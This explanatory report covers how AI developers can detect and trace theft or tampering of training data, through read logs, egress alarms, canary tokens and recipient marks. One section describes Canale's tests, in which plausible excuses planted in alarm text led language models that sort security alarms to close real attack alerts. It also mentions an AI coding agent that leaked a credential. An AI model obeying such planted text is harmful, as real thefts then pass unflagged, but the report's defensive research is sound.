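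Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change the images that later users download. The NSA and its partners estimate that effective poisoning by this method would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases. They recommend that the publisher of the list include a hash of each image and that users discard any image that doesn't match. This check doesn't work for newly crawled pages, which have no earlier version to compare with. Signing a file list also doesn't reveal changes made to the data before the list was signed.

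Hashes can also protect the read logs. If each entry contains the hash of the previous one, anyone who edits an old entry must recalculate the hashes in all later entries to hide the change. A copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change even then.

### Fewer copies, shorter access and no working keys

A developer that keeps fewer copies of its training data has fewer to investigate after an incident. Researchers can read the master copy over the network instead of downloading it, which also records their use in the read log. Workspaces can delete downloaded data automatically after a month unless someone asks for more time.

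Access should also expire. The LiteLLM attackers took up to a day to start exploring victims' storage, so a password that expired after an hour would usually have been useless to them. Because training runs can last for months, their software has to renew its access automatically. Attackers could then steal the credential it uses for renewal, which the developer should make work only from the cluster's own machines.

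A developer can't count on being warned that its keys were stolen. Help Net Security reports that Hudson Rock could link only 118,829 of the 433,909 files stolen in the LiteLLM attack, a little over a quarter, to company domains. Many of the rest contain passwords and cloud keys but nothing to identify the owner. In one case, the email address in a file pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. The inventory lists which keys open each dataset, so the developer can replace them without waiting for a warning.

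Datasets can also contain passwords and keys, because programmers leave them in code that crawlers collect and users paste them into chatbots. Whoever steals such a dataset may then be able to break into the systems that these credentials protect. Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files in all, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

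TruffleHog looks for text that matches the format of a known type of credential, then tries it with the service that issued it. For an earlier scan of 400 terabytes of web pages, described in Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*, the company used 20 servers. Each one downloaded a file of about four gigabytes, unpacked it, split it into web records and ran TruffleHog on them, keeping only the credentials that worked. In the Hugging Face scan, the company also checked what some of the credentials gave access to. To avoid reading anyone's data, it looked only at information such as database size and did not list or download files.

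Truffle Security has a commercial interest in large numbers, but whether a service accepts a key is an objective test. Many of the keys open nothing important. Ayrey notes that the database names suggest tutorials and hobby projects, and that databases of one common type, MongoDB, had a median size of 2.8 megabytes. But other keys gave access to 51.7 terabytes of private cloud storage, and 237 allowed the holder to write to Hugging Face accounts, so a thief could have tampered with models or datasets stored there. The total may be too low. Ayrey counted 3,343 working AWS keys, while a later study by the same company found 8,482 in Hugging Face's public datasets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. The scan did not cover developers' private datasets, but those that draw on the same websites and code probably contain similar keys.

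Searching only a dataset's text misses some of the access keys in it. *Hugging Face security analysis*, by it4sec, reports Ayrey's finding that a popular image generator, ComfyUI, could store users' keys in the hidden data of the pictures it made. Keys also spread quickly when datasets are copied. Ayrey traced a Brazilian lending company's key to somebody who had pasted code into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which other users had copied about 18 times.

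Deleting a key from the dataset therefore does not solve the problem. The service that issued the key has to cancel it, and often nobody asks it to. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports on a scan of The Stack v3, a collection of public code for training models. The credentials that still worked in July 2026 had been public for a median of 784 days. The company estimated this from the date of each file's last change, using the earliest date when a key appeared in several files. Some issuers do much better than others. According to Хакер's *Репозитории на GitHub раскрывают более 543 000 учетных данных* (2026), one of 101,886 tokens for npm, a store of JavaScript software, still worked, compared with 69,041 of 126,963 credentials for Google Cloud service accounts. A developer that finds its own keys in a dataset should cancel them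 at once. If it finds other people's keys, it should remove them before making further copies of the dataset and report them to the issuer, though the issuer may not act.

### What to require of suppliers

Much of this is impossible for data on a supplier's computers unless the contract provides for it. The contract should require the supplier to log every read of the developer's data, keep the logs as long as the developer keeps its own, and hand them over within a day or two of a request. It should also require a separate log for each customer. Otherwise a supplier like Mercor, which works for several rival developers, could refuse to share a log because it shows what the others are doing.

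The contract should require the supplier to notify the developer within 24 hours of first reasonably suspecting a theft. If the notice period begins only when the supplier confirms the theft, the supplier controls when it starts. Mercor took until late June to tell its experts whether an intruder had taken their data in March. The contract should also require notice of compromised software. If the supplier has installed something like the altered LiteLLM, the developer needs to know that day, even if no one has found evidence of theft, so that it can cancel the supplier's keys and stop deliveries.

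Deletion is harder to prove, because no document can show that a supplier has no other copy. A developer can ask for evidence that the deletion took place, but logs may not contain it. Google Cloud records deletions in the same kind of log that is off by default, and its audit logs leave out files removed by an automatic expiry rule. A supplier that deletes old drafts this way needs usage logs to show it. Cryptographic erasure is one of the methods the NSA and its partners recommend. The supplier encrypts the data and later destroys the encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. For this to work in shared storage, each customer's data needs its own key. Destroying the key does not affect copies that a contractor has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

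The contract should also require a signed manifest with every delivery and hold any subcontractor, such as the operator of a labelling tool, to the same terms.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA and its partners wrote *AI Data Security* mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work, although it covers training data at length. The ten practices it recommends are meant mainly to prevent harm, but several would also help an investigator.

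| Practice | Use after a theft or tampering |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track where data came from | Shows where an altered example entered |
| Check hashes in storage and transport | Shows which files changed |
| Sign the original data and each revision | Shows who approved a change |
| Use trusted computing infrastructure | Limits the machines that need examining |
| Classify data and control access | Narrows down the accounts that could have read it |
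| Encrypt data | Copied files may be useless to a thief without the key |
| Use certified storage devices | Makes the encryption harder to defeat |
| Mask personal details and use other privacy techniques | Reduces what the thief learned about people |
| Delete data securely | Rules out old drives as the source of a leak |
| Assess risks regularly | Gives investigators a list of known weaknesses |

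None of the guidance's ten recommendations covers logging who read each file, requiring suppliers to report a breach within a set time, or following a procedure for responding to an incident. "Incident response planning" appears only in a table of the stages of an AI system's life. The rule for a failed certificate check is the closest thing to a response procedure, but the guidance does not specify who may stop the training run, how to preserve the evidence or whom to tell.

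## Spotting theft while data is being read or copied out

Read logs let a developer reconstruct a theft afterwards. To catch one in progress, a person or a program must distinguish it from ordinary reads, and much ordinary work at an AI company resembles theft. A training job reads every file in a dataset. Researchers copy samples to their workspaces every day, often from datasets they have not opened before. An intruder using an employee's stolen password appears in the log under that employee's name.

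### Size and speed

The simplest thing to watch is egress, all the traffic that leaves a network. Whether a theft shows up there depends mostly on the size of the dataset.

Language models read text as tokens, short pieces of words that average about four bytes each in English. A collection of 15 trillion tokens is therefore about 60 terabytes, or 20 if compression shrinks it to a third. The published web collection that Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes has the same number of tokens and takes up 44 terabytes on disk. By contrast, 50,000 expert-written examples of eight kilobytes each total 400 megabytes.

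The table assumes a connection of one gigabit per second. The last column shows how long a thief would take to copy out the data while staying below an alarm set at 100 gigabytes a day.

| Dataset | Size | Time at full speed | Time below the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, 15 trillion tokens, compressed | 20 TB | 44 hours | 200 days |
| FineWeb | 44 TB | 98 hours | 440 days |
| Ten million user conversations of 5 KB | 50 GB | 7 minutes | Same day |
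| 50,000 expert examples of 8 KB | 400 MB | 3 seconds | Same day |

The alarm is not triggered by the theft of the expert examples, which use 0.4% of the daily allowance. Lowering the threshold to 400 megabytes would not help much, because a long video call can use that much. The alarm does slow the theft of web text, which takes 200 days instead of two. How much that delay helps depends on how soon somebody notices the intruder in some other way.

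### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports that the median dwell time (the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery) was 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). In 14 days, an intruder copying at full speed could take about 150 terabytes. An intruder who stayed below the 100-gigabyte daily alarm could take up to 1.4 terabytes, or 7% of the compressed web text.

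The delay is less useful against patient attackers. The median intrusion lasted 122 days, both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote technical jobs to get inside a company. In that time, an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold can copy 61% of the web text. Intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, long enough to copy all of it.

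Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders notified them in 34% of cases and the attackers did in 14%, though attackers did so in 44% of ransomware cases. Dwell time ends when a ransom note arrives, so extortion probably lowers the overall median. A developer worried about quieter thieves, such as competitors, should expect a dwell time closer to 122 days than 14, and perhaps longer, because Mandiant's figures exclude undiscovered intrusions.

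### Signals and what they miss

Instead of applying one fixed threshold to every account, a program can compare each account with its own past behaviour. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company of 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. The simulator logged about 415,000 events a day and mixed in 26 kinds of attack. No method that kept false alarms to ten a day caught bulk thefts that left traces in only one log, such as a read of a whole database table. Canale then added a record of normal reading for each account, table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 such thefts and added no false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised false alarms during nightly backups. Canale designed the fix after seeing which thefts had been missed, so it would probably do less well against new ones.

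The destination of traffic can also be a sign of theft. A training cluster rarely needs to connect to outside addresses, so an alarm for any unfamiliar address works well there. It works less well on researchers' machines, because thieves can use the same websites as the staff. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* reports that the intruder sent its commands through public services.

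An account's first read of a dataset can also raise an alarm. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, has alerts of this type. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, reproduces one that lists an account's first use of storage commands, or use of them from an unusual location, as examples of suspicious behaviour. GuardDuty raises alerts about reads of stored files only if the customer has S3 Protection turned on, according to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types*.

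But first-time access is extremely common. Canale also used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had acted as intruders. Alarms for unfamiliar combinations of user and machine went off 32,000 times a day, and the testers' logins looked like millions of innocent ones. With false alarms kept to a tolerable number, Canale's methods found the testers only once. A thief using the account of someone who reads the dataset every day would not set off this alarm.

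Intruders who don't know where the valuable data is have to look around. If a speech researcher's account opens legal contracts, licensed books and a safety test in one afternoon, that is a good reason to phone the researcher. Looking for this pattern misses thieves who already know which dataset they want, as insiders usually do. It also flags data engineers, whose work involves all kinds of data, so the developer should compare each person's access with that of colleagues in the same job.

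The developer can compare reads by the training cluster's own account with the job schedule. Training reads all the data, but slowly. A run that goes through 60 terabytes once in 60 days reads about 12 megabytes per second, roughly a tenth of what a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection. Faster reads are suspicious, as are any reads when no job is running, but jobs that clean or convert data also read as fast as they can. A thief who controls the training program can also copy the examples as they pass through it, without causing any extra reads.

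A new access key, or an old one used from a new place, may mean that someone has stolen an account. Mandiant has seen attackers avoid this alarm by stealing session tokens, small files that keep a user logged in. These often remain valid after the user logs out, and they let the thief skip the second security check. Stolen keys can also stay useful for a long time. Verizon's 2025 breach report, as summarised in ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets exposed in GitHub repositories. AWS's GuardDuty also alerts on unusual commands that turn off logs, but gives the alert only medium severity by default. Developers should treat it as urgent when the account can read expensive datasets.

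Some thefts send no traffic out of the developer's network, because the data never leaves the cloud provider. An intruder can take a snapshot, a copy of a whole disk, and share it with another account at the same provider. Mandiant describes attackers who cloned the disks of virtual machines and extracted password databases from the clones without logging in to the machines. An intruder can also make the files public. GuardDuty does not analyse anonymous reads, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Protection in Amazon GuardDuty*, so it will not flag anonymous downloads of those files.

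Developers should set an alert for any change to a valuable dataset's sharing settings. Few people have a reason to change them, so someone can check every change by hand. The alert won't catch theft through access that already exists for a good reason, such as a supplier's account or a download link that a researcher made years ago.

Insiders are the hardest to notice, because they have permission to read what they take. Just under 4% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) involved deliberate misuse of access. Verizon cautions that the figure partly depends on how well its contributors can detect insiders. It recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with access to the most sensitive data when they resign or lose their jobs, and says this "has caught numerous breaches", without giving a number. The review should cover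 several months, since somebody who plans to take data may copy it before giving notice. It won't catch a contractor who rewrites tasks from memory, and a developer may never hear that a supplier's contractor has left.

Only a minority of these insiders are spies. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, such as when an employee emailed files to a personal account to work from home, and money in 33%. Employees also paste company data into AI services that their employer has not approved. In Verizon's data from leak-prevention software, this is now the third most common violation committed without harmful intent, and it is four times as frequent as a year earlier. Alarms triggered by large transfers miss it, because an expert-written task is only a few kilobytes of text.

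### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company checks 2,000 accounts on each of 250 working days, or 500,000 checks a year. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent cases (its false positive rate), it produces about 500 false alarms a year. If thieves are active on two of those days and the check has an 80% chance of catching them each day, it also produces an average of 1.6 true alarms. Real thefts then make up about 0.3% of all alarms (1.6 of 501.6).

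Staff can manage two false alarms per working day from one signal, but eight separate signals with the same error rate could produce 4,000 a year, and staff who have dismissed hundreds in a row will start to dismiss them faster. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI system for sorting alarms, cites industry reports in which 40–45% of security alarms are false and academic work in which the share approaches 99%. The higher figure is the better guide here because theft of training data is rarer than most security incidents.

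The developer can improve the odds that an alert is a real theft by requiring two signals on the same day or by watching fewer accounts. In the table, each signal alone catches 80% of theft days, but requiring both catches 64%.

| Method | Accounts | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 2,000 | 500 | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| Two signals, unrelated errors | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 72% |
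| Two signals, related errors | 2,000 | 50 | 1.3 | 2.5% |
| One signal, most valuable datasets only | 40 | 10 | 1.6 | 14% |
| Two signals, related errors, most valuable datasets only | 40 | 1 | 1.3 | 56% |

The second row is too optimistic because it assumes that the two signals' errors are independent. A researcher who joins a new project reads unfamiliar datasets and copies a lot of data in the same week, which can trigger both signals. The rows with related errors assume that one in ten of the first signal's false alarms coincides with a false alarm from the second.

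Monitoring only the 40 accounts that can read the most valuable datasets helps more than the second signal does, but it requires an inventory of who can read each dataset. The figures apply only if both thefts involve those datasets, and this monitoring would miss the theft of any other data. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a company whose other data is mostly web text.

Requiring two signals is a crude rule, and Canale tested a finer one. Each account has a risk between 0 and 1, and every signal raises it:

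new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

The weight is the signal's score divided by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day this type of signal goes off. A signal with a score of 0.8 that goes off ten times a day has a weight of 0.4, and one with the same score that goes off once a day has a weight of 0.73. If both occur, the account's risk rises from zero to 0.84, above the alarm level of 0.7. A first-time alarm that goes off 32,000 times a day gets almost no weight, even when it flags a real theft.

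In the simulation, this formula produced 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 for a version that discounted common signals less heavily. Both versions found 62% of the attacks. But the simulation has about 35 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than any real company, so a much smaller share of a real security team's alarms would be true. The methods also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. Canale's complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but 17% of the rest.

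The risk also has to fade, or every busy employee would eventually reach the alarm level. In Canale, lengthening the risk's half-life (the time it takes to fall by half) from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. But with a half-life of six hours, only a sixteenth of the risk remains after a day, so a thief who takes a little each day can stay below the alarm level indefinitely. For its most valuable datasets, a developer can add a measure that does not fade, such as the share of the examples that each person has opened in the past 90 days.

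Mandiant recommends treating even routine malware alarms as urgent, because the median time a group of attackers takes to hand its access to a partner fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The advice is sound for machines that hold valuable data, but applying it to every machine in the company would bring back the overload.

### Language models that sort alarms

Sorting alarms with a language model, as Hugging Face did in July, is appealing because a model can read every alarm without fatigue.

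*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on recorded network alarms. On one set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every real attack and correctly dismissed 46 of 50 false alarms. On another, GPT-5 dismissed every false alarm but missed one of the five real attacks, which are too few to estimate its miss rate reliably. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, dismissed only 14 of 30 false alarms on the same set. If a model matched Claude's results on the 500 false alarms in the example above, 40 would remain alongside the 1.6 real ones, raising the share of real alarms from 0.3% to about 4%.

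Those results may overstate how well the models would do in practice, because the test gives them a file of network traffic that already contains the relevant evidence, while an analyst has to decide which logs to search. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) makes this criticism and introduces a test, ALERT-BENCH, in which a model starts from one alarm and searches a live log system before deciding.

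Canale measured how many detected attacks are missed because their alarms are closed during sorting. Two of Google's Gemini models closed about 90% of the false alarms they saw, but they also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31% to 44%). An overall accuracy score would hide this, because it counts a missed theft and a needless phone call as one error each.

Attackers can also write text that the model will read, such as the name of a program or the reason given for an access request. In Canale's tests, crude orders to classify an alarm as harmless rarely worked, but plausible excuses did better, such as a note that the site reliability team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, an attacker who could see the model's verdicts got the weaker Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it had not already closed unprompted, and the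 stronger one to close 17%. An outside thief would not normally see the verdicts, so these figures are closer to the worst case. But an excuse for copying training data is easy to invent, since a job labelled "duplicate removal" has a legitimate reason to read a whole dataset.

Canale addressed this by limiting what the model could decide. The riskiest alarms went directly to a person, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. With these limits, the stronger model reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day in three simulated runs and lost none of the detected attacks, but it lost four in three later runs. A developer can similarly send every alarm about its most valuable datasets to a person. The example above has about ten such alarms a year, so automating their review is hardly worthwhile.

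### Limits that slow a thief down

Alarms come too late to save the expert examples, which can be copied in three seconds. When Canale let the system act on the model's verdicts automatically, it contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, and two of its 16 actions a day hit innocent activity. When a person reviewed every alarm, containment took 28.7 minutes.

Limiting how much each account can read can make a theft last long enough to notice. For small datasets, the limit should count examples instead of bytes. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each example gets through 160 in a working day, so a daily limit of 500 per account would inconvenience almost nobody. A thief would then need 100 days to read a dataset of 50,000 examples, or ten days with ten stolen accounts. Suppliers can apply the same limit in their labelling tools by showing contractors one task at a time and removing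 the download button. The developer's own alarms don't cover a supplier's systems, and Verizon reports that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches in its 2026 data, up from 30% a year earlier.

The training cluster has to read data in bulk, so its account needs a different restriction. The cluster can be cut off from the internet except for a short list of approved addresses. A daily cap on total outbound traffic then protects the largest files. At 100 gigabytes a day, copying out the weights of a 500-gigabyte model would take five days. The cap should block further traffic once it is reached, because staff may not respond to a Saturday alarm until Monday.

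Export approval requires a second person to agree before anyone copies a valuable dataset out of its normal storage. The approvals also help detect theft because they form a list of legitimate exports, and any large copy that isn't on it is suspicious. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, recommends watching for unusual bulk operations and misuse of the tokens that connect one online service to another. A list of expected transfers makes both much easier to judge.

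Approval can become a formality. In one attack in Canale's simulation, a colleague approves an insider's request within seconds, so developers should log how long each approval took as well as who gave it. Too many requests tire reviewers just as too many alarms do, and people may be tempted to email themselves the file if approval is slow. A researcher with an ordinary reason to export data should be able to get an answer within the hour.

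## Planted records and tokens that show a dataset has left

Alarms and read limits work only on systems the developer controls. The developer can trace a copy on a supplier's server or a thief's disk only by preparing the data beforehand. It can plant canary tokens, which are links or credentials that nobody should use and that alert the developer if somebody does. It can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, then compare a leaked copy with its records to find out whose it was.

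### Planting a token

The simplest token is a web address. The developer buys a plain-looking domain, adds a long random string to make a unique address, and sets the server to report the time and network address of any visitor. With 128 random bits in the string, nobody will find the address by guessing. A cloud key takes a little more work. The developer opens a separate, empty account, creates a key with no permissions, and sets an alert for any request made with it. A thief who tries the key sees an error message and triggers the alert. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* recommends Canarytokens, a free service from the company Thinkst, for setting up tokens in minutes.

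Keys make better bait than links because many thieves collect and test them automatically. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that stole 53 canary AWS keys from a group of decoy servers over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the key on Bedrock, Amazon's AI service. Money is good bait too. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports on a test of routers, which are services that pass users' requests on to AI models. One router took the money from a digital-currency wallet whose private key the researchers had planted, and 17 free routers used AWS canary keys that the researchers had sent through them.

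A token in a settings file beside the dataset catches intruders who look around or who run a program that harvests credentials, such as the altered LiteLLM. But a thief who copies only the examples leaves that file behind, so the developer should also put tokens in the examples, where they have to suit their surroundings. In a set of user conversations, an invented user could paste a key into a question about broken code, as real users do. In a spreadsheet task, the imitation application could have a file with a database login.

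A thief who takes only part of the data may miss every token. If 50 of 50,000 examples contain one, a random 5% sample has a 7.7% chance of containing none (0.95^50). With 100 tokens, the chance is 0.6%.

Each token should appear in only one copy, so that an alarm points to a particular supplier, workspace or backup. Real credentials often don't work for this because they appear in more than one place. In Truffle Security's scan of web pages, 63% of the working credentials appeared on more than one page and one appeared 57,029 times, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*. The developer needs a list of which copy contains each token, stored away from the data. It also has to sign each copy's manifest after planting the tokens, or its integrity check will report them as tampering.

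### What one use shows

Honest staff often set off alarms for unusual reading, but no one's job requires opening a planted link. Suppose a developer's own software trips a token by accident once a year and a thief trips one once every three years. A quarter of the alarms would then be real, compared with 0.3% in the earlier example. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises companies to treat any use of a planted credential as an incident, which is reasonable at that rate.

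A single use of a planted token shows that a person or program read the record containing it. It doesn't show how much else they read, and the network address in the alert may not belong to the thief, because stolen keys get passed to other people. The router researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups, and strangers then used it to process 100 million tokens of text.

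Scanners cause most accidental alerts. A routine TruffleHog scan of the developer's own dataset would set off every planted key. Chat programs fetch links to show a preview, and some email filters open them to check for malware. A developer should keep a record of its own scans and compare their times with those of the alerts. It should not ignore all alerts from its own network, since an insider or an intruder may use the token from there.

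Cloud companies look for leaked keys as well. In June 2024 the security company Permiso put a working AWS key on GitHub as bait. Attackers tried it within minutes, and AWS noticed the key and warned Permiso the same day, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. If AWS sends such a warning about a key planted only in a private dataset, part of that dataset has become public, even if no thief has tried the key.

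A careful thief never uses a token, so months without an alarm are weak evidence that the data is safe. A competitor that wants the examples for training can delete every link and key with a short program. Thieves who want keys can sometimes recognise a decoy, because an AWS key's identifier encodes its account number. They can compare that number with those of well-known decoy services without contacting Amazon. Decoy keys from the developer's own empty account are harder to recognise.

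The developer also has to keep tokens out of training. Models sometimes memorise text and repeat it, so a chatbot could give the planted link to a user, who sets off a false alarm by opening it. With reinforcement-learning tasks, the model could set one off during training by finding the decoy login and trying it. The safest course is to put tokens in examples that serve no other purpose, such as drafts that reviewers rejected, and have the loading program skip them. The program's list of what to skip should exist only on the training cluster, because an intruder who gets both the list and the data can remove every token.

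### The Dragos experiment

Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested the method on a large scale in 2026. HD Moore, its chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a tool for testing whether systems can be broken into, led the work. His team planted tokens in prompts, the text that users send to a model, rather than in training sets. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each contained unique links and working credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts.

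A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. A router chooses among the hosting providers that run the model, and a reseller may stand in between. Under30CEO reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages and how images were fetched. Hundreds of those routes included a system the team could not identify.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) announced the results on 19 November. Attackers had been stealing data from three hosting providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. Tens of thousands of requests to AWS used the stolen keys.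 On 1 November the same attacker added ARTEX, an AI program for testing ways to break into systems. Real customers' requests went through the same machines, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

Sending two million prompts over 20 weeks, or about ten a minute, probably helped. A company that sent one test prompt a day would probably have missed such short periods.

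Some prompts leaked without any break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with its ordinary logging tools. Some US-based providers passed prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Another planted link was opened from China 24 days after Dragos sent it, and several devices opened it afterwards, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. Strangers also opened links in prompts that Dragos had sent under Zero Data Retention, a setting meant to stop a provider from storing requests.

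OpenRouter, a large router, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model), some of them as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and began adapting Dragos's tests for continuous use. It will restore an endpoint's status only after suitable checks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

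OpenRouter did not name the providers it dropped, but it linked to notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies these as the three, perhaps for that reason, and summarises their explanations:

| Provider | Explanation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
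| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests sent through OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests to the model's maker, MiniMax | 28 May to 11 November |

Phala's dates fit the largest breach Dragos described. Novita's notice describes a mistake, not an intrusion, so at least one of the three breached providers may not have come forward by then. Dragos sells security services and benefits from alarming findings, but OpenRouter acted on its findings and the providers' notices support part of its account. Techno-Science cautions that the experiment does not show that all providers leak.

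Thieves would probably trigger tokens in a training set less often. The attackers at the hosting providers wanted credentials, but a competitor stealing legal analyses has no reason to try a key. A developer can still put different tokens in each supplier's copy and learn of an intrusion that the supplier has missed, as all three hosting providers had. The results apply more directly to user conversations, which pass through routers and hosting providers before anyone trains on them.

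### Recipient marks

A token reveals a leak only if somebody uses it, whereas a recipient mark, a small difference between the copies given to different recipients, can identify whose copy leaked whenever the developer sees a leaked copy.

Suppose a developer sends the same 50,000 examples to 12 suppliers for checking. It chooses 200 places where two versions are equally good, such as "about 40 invoices" and "roughly 40 invoices", and tosses a coin to decide which version each supplier gets at each place. It records the results in a table, with a row for each supplier. When a leaked copy appears, the developer checks which versions it contains and looks for the supplier whose row matches.

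A leaked sample of 5% contains about ten of the 200 marks. The supplier it came from matches all ten. An innocent supplier has a one-in-two chance of matching each mark, so a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. With 11 innocent suppliers, the chance that at least one matches all ten is about 1.1%. This chance depends heavily on how many marks the sample contains, which may be anywhere from about four to 16.

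| Marks in the sample | Chance that some innocent supplier matches them all |
|---|---|
| 4 | 51% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 16 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 0.001% |

To get ten marks from a 1% sample, the developer would need 1,000 marked places. It should also give its own master copy a row in the table. Otherwise a sample stolen from the developer's storage might match a supplier by chance, and no better match would reveal the error. A correct match identifies the copy but not the thief, since an intruder may have taken it from the supplier. An employee who can read the table could also frame a supplier by leaking a copy with that supplier's marks, so few people should have access to the table.

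Thieves can damage marks without looking for them. Converting text to lower case and evening out the spaces destroys any mark hidden in capitals or spacing. Marks hidden in word choice survive that, but are lost if a language model rewrites every example. Marks in the content are more durable. A spreadsheet task could give the March revenue as 41,200 in one copy and 41,700 in another, with a different reference solution for each. A rewrite that changed the figure would break the task, because the reference solution would no longer match.

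Deleting marks only makes the sample smaller. Rewriting that changes marks at random does more harm, because even the real source no longer matches every mark. Accepting eight matches out of ten, instead of requiring all ten, raises the chance that some innocent supplier passes from 1.1% to 46%. With 40 marks in the sample, the developer could accept 32 matches and keep that chance at about 0.1%.

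### Recipients who compare copies

Two suppliers who compare their copies will find differences at about 100 of the 200 places, and can choose either version at each. They can't detect the other 100 marks because their copies agree there. If they choose at random, each one's copy will still match the leaked dataset at about 150 places, while an innocent supplier's copy will match at about 100 and rarely more than 120.

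Three suppliers can hide better by combining their copies. Wherever the copies differ, two have one version and the third has the other, and the suppliers always use the version that only one of them has. Each supplier then matches the leaked dataset at about half of all the marked places, as an innocent supplier would. An intruder who broke into all three, perhaps through one piece of compromised software, could do the same without the suppliers' cooperation.

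In 2003 Gábor Tardos published a code that resists collusion between suppliers. For each place where copies can differ, the developer picks a secret probability of giving a supplier one version, rather than tossing a fair coin. The probability is often close to 0 or 1, so one version is often rare. After a leak, the developer scores each supplier at every place. If one supplier in ten receives a version and the leaked copy contains it, a supplier who received it gains 3 points and one who did not loses a third of a point. Innocent suppliers average zero, because 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓. Tardos proved that at least one colluder will almost certainly score above a threshold that innocent suppliers almost never reach, whatever versions the colluders choose.

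The code needs many marks. In its original form the number is

marks = 100 × c² × ln(n/ε)

where c is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, n is the number of recipients and ε is the accepted chance of accusing an innocent one. For three colluders among 12 suppliers and a 1% chance of error, this comes to about 6,400 marks, all of which must be in the leaked copy. Later researchers reduced the number considerably, but it still grows with the square of c.

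With only 12 suppliers and a complete leaked copy, a developer does not need such a code. A program can test all 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Wherever the members of a group have the same version, a leak made from their copies must have it too. Three innocent suppliers have a 7/8 chance of passing this test at one place, and about a 1 in 400 billion chance of passing it at all 200. But they pass it 26% of the time on a sample with ten marks, so a small sample will not expose colluders.

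### Matching a leaked sample to a dataset

Sellers sometimes invent data or repackage an old leak, so a developer first has to check whether the data on offer is its own. It can start with the samples that sellers publish, as Mercor's customers could with those from Lapsus$. If a sample includes whole files, their hashes may match those in the developer's manifest. Edited or partial files won't match, so for most samples the developer has to compare the text itself.

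The usual method is to break each text into overlapping word sequences and divide the number of shared sequences by the total number of distinct ones. For example, "the tenant must give ninety days notice in writing" and a leaked version with "sixty" in place of "ninety" each contain seven three-word sequences. They share four of the ten distinct sequences, so their similarity is 40%. Real comparisons use longer texts and often sequences of five or more words, which rarely match by accident.

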